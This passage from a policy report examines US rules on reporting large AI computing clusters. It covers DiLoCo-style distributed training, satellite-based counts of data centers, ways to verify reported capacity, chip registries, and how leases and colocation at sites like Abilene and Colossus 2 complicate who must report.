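In DiLoCo, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others. The groups then compare how far their copies have moved:

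average change = mean over all groups of (parameters at the start − parameters now)

A second optimizer uses this average to update the shared model, and every group starts again from the result. Suppose one parameter starts at 5.0 and two groups move it to 4.6 and 4.8. The decreases are 0.4 and 0.2, which average 0.3, so simple averaging would set the parameter to 4.7. DiLoCo also uses the direction of earlier updates, which its developers found gave much better models. If the groups synchronize every 100 steps, they send about a hundredth as much data as in ordinary training.

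*What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) recounts early tests in which models trained across up to eight groups predicted text as well as ordinarily trained models. However, researchers had done little to check whether they were equally good at actual tasks. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the model in fragments, one after another, so that the groups don't all need a large burst of bandwidth at once. Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google published in April 2026, also lets groups keep training without waiting for one another. A central program collects updates from whichever groups are ready, and a group that has broken down catches up later.

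The largest tests appear in *DiLoCoX* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) and in two accounts of Google's work, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) and a shorter company post, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026).

| Test | Parameters | Set-up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | 107 billion | Network of 1 Gbit/s | "Negligible" loss in learning; 357 times as fast as ordinary training on the same network |
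| Douillard | 12 billion | Four US regions, 2–5 Gbit/s | More than 20 times as fast as conventional synchronization |
| Douillard, Rush and colleagues | 9 billion | Eight groups of chips | Matched ordinary training on benchmarks |
| Douillard, Rush and colleagues | 5 billion | Eight groups, with simulated breakdowns in a cluster of 1.2 million chips | 88% useful time, against 58% for ordinary training |

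The speedups in the table are less impressive than they look because they are measured against conventional synchronization over slow connections, which no sensible developer would use for a large model. The benchmark scores are more informative because they show whether a method made the model worse. Google's models averaged 64.1 percent with Decoupled DiLoCo and 64.4 percent with ordinary training.

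The experiments are also small. Training a model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. The 5-billion-parameter model was trained on a trillion tokens, which took about 3 × 10^22 operations, or 1/3,300 of the model threshold. The 1.2 million chips were simulated, and Google's real experiments used thousands. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites research showing that these methods improve relative to ordinary training as models grow. Expecting the same at full scale is still an extrapolation, and no developer appears to have announced a leading model trained this way.

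Decoupled DiLoCo also lets the set of machines change during a run. In one test, Douillard, Rush and colleagues started with four groups and at times added up to twelve more, to simulate using chips that other work had left free. The run took 62 percent as long as it would have with four groups throughout. They also combined two generations of TPU in one run. In the order, a cluster is a fixed set of machines with one capacity, which doesn't describe a run like this very well.

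### Drawing the definition around a site

The single-datacenter condition therefore poorly described how leading developers trained models, even when the order was new. The government would still have learned about large sites. Microsoft, for example, would have had to report both Fairwater sites because each would easily have crossed the cluster threshold by itself. But an official who took each report as a limit on the largest possible run would have underestimated it. If two connected sites each have a capacity of 5 × 10^20 OP/s, each could perform at most 1.4 × 10^27 operations over 90 days at 35 percent utilization, while a run that used both could reach 2.7 × 10^27.

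The proposed rule dropped the condition, but it would have counted connected sites as one cluster only if the link between them was "data center networking" of over 300 Gbit/s. Dedicated networks like Google's and Microsoft's probably exceed that speed in total. But Microsoft calls its connection between sites an "AI WAN" (a wide-area network) and distinguishes it from the networks within a site, so a company could reasonably have read the rule as counting its sites separately.

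DiLoCo-style training falls outside the definition on any reading. The four regions in Google's test had connections of 2 to 5 Gbit/s, at most a sixtieth of the speed in the proposed rule. Even ordinary synchronous training might not have counted under that rule. In Google's simulation, a run over eight data centers needed 198 Gbit/s, above the order's 100 Gbit/s but below the proposed rule's 300. BIS therefore removed one obstacle to counting connected sites together but made the other larger by raising the networking speed.

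Lowering the speed threshold to 1 Gbit/s wouldn't solve the problem. Almost any two modern data centers can exchange data that fast, so all of a large company's sites would count as one cluster, and the location in the report would mean little.

A better fix would be to stop using the network to decide what counts toward the threshold. BIS could have applied the threshold to each company's total AI capacity and asked companies above it to list their sites, the capacity of each, and the speed of the connections between them. Officials could then add up the sites they thought could work together, and revise the sum as training methods changed. But a company's total capacity puts a much higher ceiling on how much training it could have done than any one site's capacity does, so the total would rule out even fewer claims about what it had trained.

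Measurements at each site would still be useful when a training run is spread over several sites. Under both synchronous training and DiLoCo, the chips at each site work through ordinary training steps, so a meter there should detect the repeating pattern. In synchronous training, the pattern should have the same timing at every site, which would suggest that the sites were working on one model. With Decoupled DiLoCo, each site runs at its own pace, so an inspector would need records of traffic between sites, or the developer's own account, to tell one large run from several small ones.

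## Counts of large clusters and outside checks on reported capacity

Officials can only measure a site they know about. In its proposed rule of September 2024, BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. It gave this figure in the Federal Register because an agency must study a rule's effect on small businesses unless it certifies that the effect will be minor. BIS therefore only had to show that small firms can't afford this much computing. It didn't estimate the number of clusters, and the one outside source it cited for the company estimate was a count of large AI models.

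Later data make the lower figure of zero plausible. Epoch AI puts the first Colossus site, which SpaceX now owns, at about 100,000 H100s on September 2, 2024, nine days before BIS published the rule. That is just under the cluster threshold at the 16-bit rating and about twice it at the 8-bit rating. Google's site in Papillion, Nebraska, had the equivalent of about 80,000 H100s. Of the sites that Epoch AI has since found, BIS could have counted either zero or two over the threshold, depending on the precision used, which the rule didn't specify.

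### Counting from announcements

For *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues collected data on about 500 systems that opened between 2019 and early 2025, using company announcements, web searches and the Top500, a voluntary ranking of supercomputers. Each system had to be on a single campus and have at least 1 percent of the performance of the leading system at the time.

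The performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months, with about half of the growth coming from more chips and half from faster ones. Companies' share of total capacity rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025, while the share held by governments and universities fell below 20 percent. The United States had about three quarters of the capacity and China had 15 percent. The largest system in March 2025 was Colossus, which by then had 200,000 chips and a 16-bit capacity of 2.0 × 10^20 OP/s, twice the threshold.

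Pilz and colleagues estimated that they had found only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, but they found about half of the systems used for the 25 largest known training runs, which are the systems that matter most to a regulator. Their coverage of Google's TPUs was poor because Google used the chips internally and published little about where it put them. A count based on announcements is likely to be least complete for developers that train on their own machines, since they have no customers for that capacity and so no need to advertise it.

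### Counting from satellite images

Epoch AI's newer tracker avoids this problem by looking at the buildings. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its researchers get leads from news reports, company statements and social media, then search satellite images for the site. They distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse by its combination of large cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they found the buildings by their resemblance to an Amazon site in Indiana. They found other Amazon and Microsoft sites by accident while looking for one of Meta's.

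The tracker now covers 99 sites. On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the tracker covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent. The range is wide because nobody outside the industry knows the total capacity.

Epoch AI states each site's capacity in H100 equivalents (H100e), based on the H100's 8-bit rating without sparsity, 1.979 × 10^15 OP/s. The cluster threshold is therefore about 50,500 H100e, or about 101,000 at 16-bit precision, where most of the chips at these sites are about half as fast. In Epoch AI's June 2026 data, 31 American sites were over the threshold at the 8-bit rating and 23 at the 16-bit rating, counting only capacity that had already opened.

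| Owner of the chips | US sites over the threshold, 8-bit | US sites over the threshold, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 12 | 7 |
| Microsoft | 5 | 4 |
| Meta | 4 | 4 |
| Amazon | 3 | 3 |
| SpaceX | 2 | 2 |
| CoreWeave | 2 | 1 |
| Oracle | 1 | 1 |
| Fluidstack | 1 | 1 |
| Not identified | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 31 | 23 |

BIS's estimate fits this table well, because it counted companies and most of the growth since 2024 has come from the same few companies building more sites. BIS also expected the owners to be rich technology companies, and the table includes no university or government laboratory. Their absence may partly reflect Epoch AI's focus on AI facilities opened since 2024. More companies could have to report if landlords or tenants counted as possessing a cluster.

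The June count is too low for the end of the year. A September 2026 list from Epoch AI includes at least six more American sites with over 100 megawatts (MW) of power for computing equipment. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) adds two Meta sites, Aiken (147,000 H100e) and Los Lunas (134,000 H100e). That brings the known American sites probably over the threshold at the 8-bit rating to about 40. The real number is likely higher, since the tracker covers only about half of the world's capacity. It is probably less than 80, though, because some of the missing capacity is abroad and much of the rest is in smaller facilities.

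These counts are of sites, but the order's reporting duty applied to clusters. Epoch AI usually groups buildings less than 10 kilometers apart into one site, and notes that they "may or may not be networked together." A site with 60,000 H100e split between two unconnected halls would be in the table, but its owner would have had no cluster to report.

### How far the largest site exceeds the threshold

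In September 2026 the largest site by power was SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at an estimated 946 MW. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) cites the filing that SpaceX prepared for investors, which describes one cluster of about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors, a second of 110,000 GB300s, and an expansion of at least 220,000 more GB300s. Epoch AI's figures imply an 8-bit rating of 5.0 × 10^15 OP/s per chip, so:

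440,000 × 5.0 × 10^15 = 2.2 × 10^21 OP/s

That is 22 times the cluster threshold at the 8-bit rating, or about 11 times at the 16-bit rating. Nvidia rates the B200, the GPU inside the GB200, about a tenth lower when it comes on an eight-GPU board, which would lower the multiples to 20 and 10. If the three groups of chips weren't connected to one another, SpaceX would have had three clusters to report, each at least 5.5 times the threshold at the 8-bit rating.

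This estimate is unusually good because it uses chip counts. For most sites, Epoch AI has to estimate computing capacity from power, and about 80 percent of its power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, according to its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). With that margin, a site estimated at 22 times the threshold could be from 16 to 31 times the threshold.

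Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, passed Colossus 2 in October with 1,037 MW. Colossus 2 has since regained the lead, and Epoch AI now puts it at 1,246 MW and 1.475 million H100e. That is 2.9 × 10^21 OP/s at 8-bit precision, which is 29 times the threshold, or about 15 times the threshold at 16-bit. Since August 2024, the record for computing at one site has doubled every seven months and the record for power every ten months, so each megawatt now supports more computing.

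Power is therefore a poor measure of computing capacity. New Carlisle led on power but had about a quarter less computing capacity than Colossus 2, because the two sites use different chips. By Epoch AI's figures, a cluster with the chips at Google's New Albany site in September 2024 needed about 137 MW to cross the threshold at the 8-bit rating. A cluster with the newer Nvidia chips at the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, needs about 41 MW.

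### Testing a capacity report from outside

Colossus 2 also shows how an official could check what an owner reports. SpaceX's filing gives 830 MW for the servers, including the planned expansion. Epoch AI added 14 percent for other computing equipment, for a total of 946 MW. It then estimated from satellite images that the cooling units could support about 850 MW and the gas turbines about 900 MW, and concluded that SpaceX had finished the expansion.

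The estimates agree to within about 10 percent. If SpaceX had reported half as many chips to the government, an official with the same images would have had good grounds to question the report, but a report that was 10 percent short would have passed.

| Evidence | What it measures | Typical error | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Construction, and the number and type of cooling units | 77 to 118 percent of known values in practice, but up to a factor of two in theory | Type of chip, internal networking, users |
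| Power permits and grid connections | Planned generators, turbines and maximum power | Varies; six estimates for each building at Abilene ranged from 139 to 190 MW | Whether the owner built what it planned, or which chips it installed |
| Company filings | Number of chips and opening dates | Small if the terms are clear, a factor of two if they aren't | Anything the company leaves out |
| Chip sales | Total computing sold, and roughly who bought it | Wide, because the figures rely on financial reports and analysts' estimates | Where the chips went and how the buyer connected them |

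Satellite images work best for checking reported capacity when the cooling equipment is outside and easy to identify. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers and estimated 210.5 MW of cooling, which almost exactly matched a permit. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook one kind of cooling unit for another and estimated an implausible 1,500 MW for a single building. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, although each can hold tens of thousands of chips.

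Data centers usually need an air quality permit for their diesel backup generators, and the permit shows how many generators a site has and how large they are. Companies often buy enough backup to cover the site's full load, but this is becoming less common at the largest sites. Some local governments don't put permits online. Permits and grid connections also show a site's maximum power rather than its actual use, which averages 60 to 80 percent of capacity.

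A company filing can give the number of chips directly, but the terms can be ambiguous. A GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 GPUs, so 50,000 GB200s would literally mean 100,000 GPUs, but a company that announces 50,000 GB200s usually means 50,000 GPUs.

Chip sales are more useful for checking a company's total than for checking one site. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports the world total from Epoch AI's sales database in January 2026. If a company had apparently bought far more chips than it reported, officials could ask where the others were. They would need to make sure the two figures came from different evidence. Epoch AI's estimate of the chips SpaceX owns, for instance, comes from its study of SpaceX's data centers, so it can't confirm that study.

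The type of chip is the hardest thing to establish from outside. When Epoch AI doesn't know which chips a site has, it assumes the owner installed whatever chips the owner was buying about three months earlier. In November 2026 it revised its estimate for a Huawei site in Wuhu, China, after changing its view of which chips were there. The power estimate fell only from 199 to 197 MW, but the computing estimate fell from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e. At the 8-bit rating, the site went from nearly twice the threshold to just over it.

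Estimates for a Google site in Pryor, Oklahoma, changed even more. Epoch AI's June figures put its capacity at about 310,000 H100e in mid-May. Epoch AI's *Google Pryor (North)* (2026), updated in late July, puts it at 26,000, about half the threshold. A later version of *Google Pryor (North)* gives 637,000, more than 12 times the threshold. New construction explains some of the increase, but the latest figure still looks doubtful, because the page lists two older types of TPU, yet the site supposedly gets more computing from each megawatt than the Lake Mariner site in New York, which uses the newer TPU v7. Google could resolve the doubt by reporting how many chips of each type it has at Pryor.

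Outsiders often can't tell who uses a site either. Epoch AI marks Google DeepMind as the "speculative" user at Pryor, and Meta as the speculative owner and user of a planned site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa.

### A registry of chips

If chip makers also had to report their sales, officials could check owners' reported capacity more precisely. Early in 2024, Sastry and colleagues proposed an international registry in which makers, sellers and resellers of AI chips would report every transfer. Each chip would have a unique identifier.

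The Future of Life Institute suggested an American version in its comment on the proposed rule, *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024). The institute asked BIS to register every cluster over the order's threshold, along with the individual GPUs in it. Chip makers would report large sales and identify the buyers. Data centers would regularly report which chips they had and how many, and owners of large clusters would report when they sold a significant number of chips.

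Such a system could catch much smaller discrepancies than satellite images can. If a maker reported selling 440,000 chips to a company whose sites accounted for 400,000, BIS could ask about the other 40,000, a gap too small for officials to detect by looking at cooling units. Sales reports would also reveal a company that kept each of its clusters below the threshold.

Chaudhry also wanted developers to tell BIS which hardware they used for each reportable training run. This would link a model to particular machines, though a developer that used its own chips would still be the only source of that information. For the longer term, Chaudhry proposed building checks into the chips to confirm their location or record their use.

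The cost of a registry depends mainly on the size of the smallest cluster it covers. Registering a few dozen large sites is manageable, even if one has 440,000 chips. The hard part would be keeping the list accurate as technicians replace broken chips, and BIS could reduce that work by registering whole servers rather than individual chips. A registry would be far more expensive under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, which sets the threshold at 16 H100s. The 15 million H100e in the world in January 2026 would be enough for more than 900,000 clusters of that size.

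A registry would also add chip makers' customer lists to the sensitive information BIS would have to protect. But it would let BIS compare a maker's sales with an owner's confidential report without showing either company's figures to the other.

Resale is harder to deal with. Chaudhry acknowledged that buyers can resell chips several times, until nobody can trace them. The comment's proposed duty to report sales would apply to companies with large clusters, so a small broker could buy some of their chips and resell them without reporting the sale. Sastry and colleagues' version also covers resellers, but other countries would need to enforce it. Neither would record a change of user when an owner rents out its chips.

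### Whether public tracking is enough

Public tracking of data centers has improved enough that capacity reports may look unnecessary. Epoch AI publishes free estimates and revises them often. The research firm SemiAnalysis sells a database covering 5,000 facilities, according to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026). The largest sites are also the hardest to hide. If the government only wanted to locate the very largest American clusters, it could find most of them without asking their owners.

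For new construction, the six months' notice that the proposed rule would have given the government is a weak argument for mandatory reports, because satellite images can reveal a new cluster earlier. They showed workers clearing land at Colossus 2 in February 2025, almost eight months before its first cluster opened. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the Abilene site would reach about a million H100e on November 1, and it did. But New Carlisle reached its projected size four months late, and in October Epoch AI cut its projection for Cedar Rapids from 3.7 million to 2.3 million H100e. Owners know their schedules better than outside observers do. Their notices would be most useful when they put new chips in an existing building, because little may change on the outside.

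The better argument for mandatory reports is that a company can ignore Epoch AI's questions or let a wrong estimate stand, whereas a company that willfully refused to answer BIS would have risked prosecution. An official who saw an unreported site in satellite images could demand a list of its chips and an explanation of how they were connected. Better tracking also weakens companies' objection that reports would expose their secrets, since anyone can already look up the location and rough size of most of their largest sites.

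Epoch AI also doesn't try to cover every cluster. In the United States, it generally includes only sites that will have at least about 100 MW of computing equipment when complete. With the newest chips at Abilene, a cluster crosses the reporting threshold at about 41 MW, so an owner could build a reportable cluster less than half the size needed for Epoch AI's list. As chips become more efficient, more clusters will fall into that gap.

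## Cases of colocated, leased and built-to-suit clusters

Epoch AI's tracker lists an owner for each site, but at many of the largest sites one company owns the building, another owns the chips, and a third trains models on them. It is hard to tell which of them would "acquire, develop, or possess" a cluster under the order.

### The layers of a site

The layers of a site, from the bottom up, are the land and building, the power supply (including cooling equipment and any generators), the accelerators in their servers, and the network that connects them. Someone also has to operate the site day to day, and some company's models run on it.

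Daily operation involves two jobs. The building operator keeps the electricity and cooling working. The cluster operator assigns machines to users, replaces failed chips and can see how busy each chip is, so it is the one likely to have something like a job-level record. Announcements often don't distinguish between these roles. In describing one deal, the law firm Paul, Weiss calls the landlord, TeraWulf, an "operator" of infrastructure and writes that its tenant, Fluidstack, "operates" clusters.

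In colocation, a tenant installs its own machines in a building that another company owns and powers. A small example is in Atlanta, where SpaceX owns 11,000 H100s and 1,448 A100s at a site named after the data center landlord QTS, according to Globaia, which republishes Epoch AI's data. Together, these chips can perform about 1.1 × 10^19 OP/s at 16-bit precision, a ninth of the cluster threshold.

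In a build-to-suit deal, the landlord builds a data center to one tenant's specifications. The tenant usually signs a long lease before construction ends, and the landlord can borrow against the promised rent.

Developers can also use chips to raise money. In a sale and leaseback, a company sells its machines to an investor and rents them back, so it gets cash and keeps using the machines. Investors can also set up a special-purpose company, which exists only to hold particular assets, to buy chips and lease them out. These deals may become much more common. The law firm BCLP reports that Nvidia has signed preliminary agreements for financing platforms intended to raise more than $500 billion of outside capital for AI infrastructure.

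### Who possesses a rented machine

Neither the order nor the proposed rule defines possession. The comments that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and SIIA sent to BIS don't discuss who should report a cluster that several companies share.

American commercial law offers a starting point for deciding who possesses a cluster. A lease gives the tenant the right to possess and use a thing while the owner keeps the title. A company that leases chips from an investor therefore possesses them, rather than the investor. A company can also possess something through an agent, so a developer that hired a contractor to run its machines would still possess them.

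The proposed rule's wording fits this distinction. BIS planned to ask developers about the "ownership and possession" of model weights, which suggests it saw the two as different. For clusters, it used the terms "acquiring," "developing" and "possession" but not ownership. An investor that owned chips but never held them would have had to report only if it had acquired a cluster.

An investor that buys chips may not have acquired a cluster. Under both texts, a cluster is a set of connected machines, and servers still in their crates aren't connected. The company that installs and cables them has arguably developed the cluster. An investor that buys a running cluster and leases it back to the seller has a much weaker argument that it hasn't acquired one.

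Landlords have a good argument that they don't have to report. The Federal Register text defines a large cluster as "a cluster of computing hardware," and a building with power and cooling isn't computing hardware. Landlords may control the electricity and who enters the building, but they normally have no right to use the tenant's machines.

Cloud customers are the hardest to classify. A customer may use every machine at a site for years, but the cloud company still holds the hardware and can cut off access, so it probably keeps possession. If the customer's own staff ran the cluster, though, the contract, whatever the parties called it, would look much more like a lease.

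### Abilene

Converge Digest's *OpenAI Infrastructure Tracker* lists six companies as partners at the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. The site began as a build-to-suit project. The developer Crusoe (2024) announced a $3.4 billion venture with the asset manager Blue Owl and the investment firm Primary Digital Infrastructure to fund two buildings on the Lancium Clean Campus. Crusoe would design, build and operate the buildings, which could hold up to 100,000 GPUs on one network. It identified the tenant only as a "Fortune 100 hyperscale tenant." Crusoe (2025) said the same two investors helped fund the larger project.

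The tenant was evidently Oracle. According to press reports quoted by Siegler, Oracle agreed to lease the site for 15 years, buy about 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips and lease the computing power to OpenAI. Stargate, the company that gives the project its name, had not invested in the site. Oracle began delivering the racks in June 2025, according to RCR Wireless News' *Crusoe brings Abilene AIDC online with Oracle partnership*. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) still listed Oracle as the owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user. By then the site had about 20 times the threshold capacity at the 8-bit rating.

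Oracle would clearly have had to report this cluster, because it bought the chips and holds them in a building it leases. Crusoe, its investors and OpenAI probably would not have had to, even though OpenAI is the company an official would most want to ask about training. The order also didn't require Oracle to name its customer.

The campus is also getting a second tenant. In March 2026 Crusoe announced that it would build two more buildings there with Microsoft, along with a 900-megawatt power plant. OpenAI had considered the expansion but chose to put the capacity elsewhere (O'Brien 2026, *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want*). An official who had listed the expansion under OpenAI would have looked for it in the wrong company's reports.

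### Colossus

*xAI's Colossus Cluster* (Measured AI) traces the ownership of the Colossus sites. xAI, which develops Grok, became a SpaceX subsidiary in February 2026. xAI's subsidiaries hold the buildings, one for Colossus 2 in Tennessee and another for Colossus 3, a few hundred feet away in Mississippi. Gas turbines power both sites without a grid connection. The energy company Solaris owns 50.1 percent of the joint venture that supplies the turbines, and xAI owns the rest.

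Bloomberg's *xAI to Raise $20 Billion After Nvidia and Others Boost Round* (October 2025) reported plans for a special-purpose company that would buy Nvidia processors and rent them to xAI for Colossus 2. An xAI subsidiary now leases computing equipment from Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm whose founder sits on SpaceX's board. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, filed before it sold shares to the public, lists three such leases with total payments of about $20.2 billion. SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries guarantees the payments. Measured AI reports that SpaceX records the Valor deals as sale-leasebacks and treats them as borrowing, which keeps the chips on SpaceX's balance sheet.

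Under the order, SpaceX would have had to report through xAI, which developed the cluster and possesses the chips as a tenant. Valor might also have had to report, depending on whether it bought a working cluster or just the servers. If it did, its report would not have had to mention Grok, and BIS would have received two descriptions of the same machines. An official who added them together would have overestimated the country's computing power.

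The proposed rule works less well for leasebacks, in which a company sells its cluster to an investor and rents it back. The company holds the machines throughout, so it never newly comes into possession of them, and only the investor would have something new to report. When the lease ends, the investor comes into possession of the chips by taking them back, and the next tenant later does too.

SpaceX also rents computing to a growing number of outside users. According to Measured AI, Anthropic's contracts cover about 325,000 GPUs, and Google has agreed to pay $920 million a month for about 110,000. The startup Reflection AI pays $150 million a month, and the US military runs classified work at Colossus 2 and 3. A list of users could soon be out of date, because SpaceX and Anthropic can each end their agreements on 90 days' notice, according to the filing that Willison quotes. The list could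 also be incomplete, because SpaceX's first earnings filing as a public company leaves one buyer of computing unnamed, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*.

### Hyperion

At Hyperion, Meta's planned campus in Louisiana, the landlord and the user are separate mostly in a legal sense. Meta (2025) announced a joint venture that would develop and own the campus, with Blue Owl's funds holding 80 percent and Meta 20 percent. The budget of about $27 billion covers the buildings and long-lived equipment for power, cooling and connectivity. Meta didn't mention servers, so it will presumably buy those itself.

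Meta will manage the construction and the finished property. It will lease the entire campus for four years at first, with options to extend. If it leaves during the first 16 years, it may have to compensate the venture for a fall in the property's value, up to a limit. The venture also borrowed money by issuing bonds under the name Beignet, and Fortune (2025) reports that BlackRock bought more than $3 billion of them.

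Meta would have to report any large cluster it installed at Hyperion. The venture probably would not. Its "connectivity" equipment may include cables that join the clusters in different buildings, but owning part of the network is a weak reason to say that the venture possesses a set of machines.

A site can change owners while officials are still examining it. A motion published by the environmental law group Earthjustice alleges that Meta changed the project's financing right after, and quite probably before, Louisiana's utility regulator approved the application in August 2025. If so, anyone relying on the application would have misidentified the owner.

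### Lake Mariner and Hawesville

TeraWulf, a bitcoin miner that now also rents space for AI, is the landlord at Lake Mariner, a former coal plant in western New York. According to Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* (2026), Core42, a subsidiary of the Emirati company G42, leases Buildings 1 and 2. Fluidstack, an AI cloud company, leases Buildings 3 to 5, which probably hold or will hold Google TPUs for Anthropic.

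Google's role is difficult to place in one layer. It designed the chips and invested in their likely user. It also guarantees $3.2 billion of Fluidstack's lease payments under the ten-year colocation agreements described in Cooley's *Fluidstack Announces Three Data Center Lease Agreements* (2025). In return, according to Paul, Weiss, it received warrants for about 14 percent of TeraWulf, so it may become a large shareholder in the landlord. Epoch AI nevertheless lists Fluidstack as the owner.

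Epoch AI's figures for mid-2026 put about 72,000 H100e in Core42's two buildings and 58,000 in Fluidstack's Building 3.

| Lake Mariner, mid-2026 | Capacity at 16-bit, OP/s | Capacity at 8-bit, OP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Core42, Buildings 1–2 | 7.1 × 10^19 | 1.4 × 10^20 |
| Fluidstack, Building 3 | 5.7 × 10^19 | 1.1 × 10^20 |
| Whole campus | 1.3 × 10^20 | 2.6 × 10^20 |

At 16-bit precision, each tenant was below the threshold even though the campus as a whole was above it. But Epoch AI expected Building 4 to open by the end of October, which would put Fluidstack well over the threshold at either precision.

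The missing reports at Lake Mariner would have mattered little, because two separate clusters with different users don't amount to one large cluster. They would matter if one developer rented both and used them together. Theseus Infrastructure, which Macquarie and GIC are setting up to build for Anthropic, could also create campuses split between tenants, since it describes Anthropic as the "anchor tenant" rather than the only one.

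Core42's case also shows how a cluster in the United States could go unreported. The proposed rule covered only US persons, so it would apparently exempt Core42 if a company registered in the Emirates held the machines directly. TeraWulf, in turn, could say that it owned only the building.

TeraWulf's newer site, in Hawesville, Kentucky, is a simpler case, and Anthropic would have to report the cluster there under either text. The landlord will spend $3.5 billion to $4 billion on buildings and permanent infrastructure, and Anthropic will fund about $10 billion of computing equipment, according to the Kentucky Public Service Commission's *TeraWulf Energy Plan Attachments*. TeraWulf expects to have about 95 full-time employees there, and Anthropic will have its own. The lease is worth about $19 billion, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic inks 20-year lease with TeraWulf*.

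### Who holds each layer and who would report

| Layer | Abilene (Oracle's part) | Colossus 2 | Hyperion | Lake Mariner, Buildings 3–5 | Hawesville |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Crusoe's venture | xAI | Meta and Blue Owl's venture | TeraWulf | TeraWulf |
| Power | Mainly the grid, with a gas plant on site | Solaris and xAI's venture | The same venture owns the equipment | TeraWulf | Local utilities |
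| Accelerators | Oracle | xAI, some on lease from Valor | Probably Meta | Fluidstack, possibly Google | Anthropic |
| Network between machines | Probably Oracle | xAI | Probably Meta | Probably Fluidstack | Probably Anthropic |
| Running the cluster | Probably Oracle | xAI | Probably Meta | Probably Fluidstack | Probably Anthropic |
| Models | OpenAI | SpaceX, Anthropic and others | Meta | Probably Anthropic | Anthropic |

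The next table applies the order's three verbs to these companies, assuming each cluster is over the threshold. "Unclear" means a company could reasonably argue it had no duty to report.

| Site | Landlord | Chip owner | Cluster operator | Outside user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene | Probably not | Yes (Oracle) | Yes (Oracle) | Unclear (OpenAI) |
| Colossus 2 | Yes, as holder of the chips (xAI) | Unclear (Valor) | Yes (xAI) | Probably not (Anthropic and others) |
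| Hyperion | Probably not | Yes (Meta) | Yes (Meta) | None |
| Lake Mariner, Buildings 1–2 | Probably not | Yes (Core42) | Yes (probably Core42) | Not known |
| Lake Mariner, Buildings 3–5 | Probably not | Yes (Fluidstack or Google) | Yes (Fluidstack) | Probably not (Anthropic) |
| Hawesville | Probably not | Yes (Anthropic) | Yes (Anthropic) | None |

Whether OpenAI has to report the cluster in Abilene is less clear than whether Anthropic has to report Colossus, because OpenAI appears to be the only user of Oracle's chips in Abilene. If Core42 held the machines through a foreign company, the proposed rule would change whether it has to report them.

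Because the order uses the word "possess", it covers a company that has the machines at every site in this table, even when investors own the chips or the building. The last column shows the weakness of this approach, since a company could rent an entire cluster, train a leading model on it and never appear in a capacity report.

### Ways around the duty

Finance companies could unintentionally make the records harder to follow. Suppose investors buy 150,000 GB200 GPUs for one site through ten special-purpose companies, each with 15,000. Each company's chips have a capacity of 7.5 × 10^19 OP/s at the 8-bit rating, so none has to report. The tenant that connects all 150,000 possesses a cluster more than seven times the threshold, but a rule that applied only to owners would miss it.

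An investor's report would also be little use if officials couldn't learn who was using the chips. Companies often keep tenants' names out of public announcements, as Crusoe did in Abilene. In May 2026 the data center developer Hut 8 declined to name the tenant of a new AI site in Texas, although the lease was worth at least $9.8 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Hut 8 to Lease Texas AI Data Center* (2026). The tenant would have had to report any large cluster of its own there. But if it only bought computing from another company in the building, BIS might not have learned its name either.

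Clusters abroad are easier to leave out of the reports. An American developer could rent a whole cluster in Norway from a Norwegian cloud company. The cloud company isn't a US person and the developer probably doesn't possess the machines, so neither would have had to report the cluster under the proposed rule. If the developer leased the same machines and ran them itself, it would have had to report them, even though it could do the same training either way. The developer would still have had to report a training run above the model threshold.

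A company determined to avoid reporting could combine these arrangements. A foreign investor could own the chips, an American contractor could run them as its agent, and a developer could buy access by the month in a building owned by someone else. The investor would say that the rule doesn't cover foreign companies, and the contractor would say that it holds the machines for someone else. The developer would say that it is only a customer, and the landlord would say that it has no computers. BIS could fairly argue that the contractor developed the cluster, but it might have to win that argument in court before it got a report.

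### When an outside company has useful records

Divided ownership can also help an official, because an outside owner or operator may have records that the official can compare with the developer's. How useful those records are depends on which layer the outsider owns or operates.

Abilene, where Oracle supplies computing to OpenAI, is the most useful of these cases. Oracle should know which machines OpenAI can use and from when, and it can probably measure how busy they are. But its bill to OpenAI may contain little detail if OpenAI pays a fixed sum for the whole site.

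At Colossus, only SpaceX's customers leave records of this kind with another company. A meter on a shared building would also measure the combined power draw of several companies' jobs, making it harder to recognize any one training run.

Valor is an outside owner that leases chips to xAI and can see almost nothing of how xAI uses them. Measured AI describes Valor's leases as "triple net," which normally means that the tenant pays for insurance, taxes and upkeep as well as rent. Valor's books would show which chips it owned and what xAI paid, including $1.9 billion in the first four months of 2026, but not what xAI ran on the chips.

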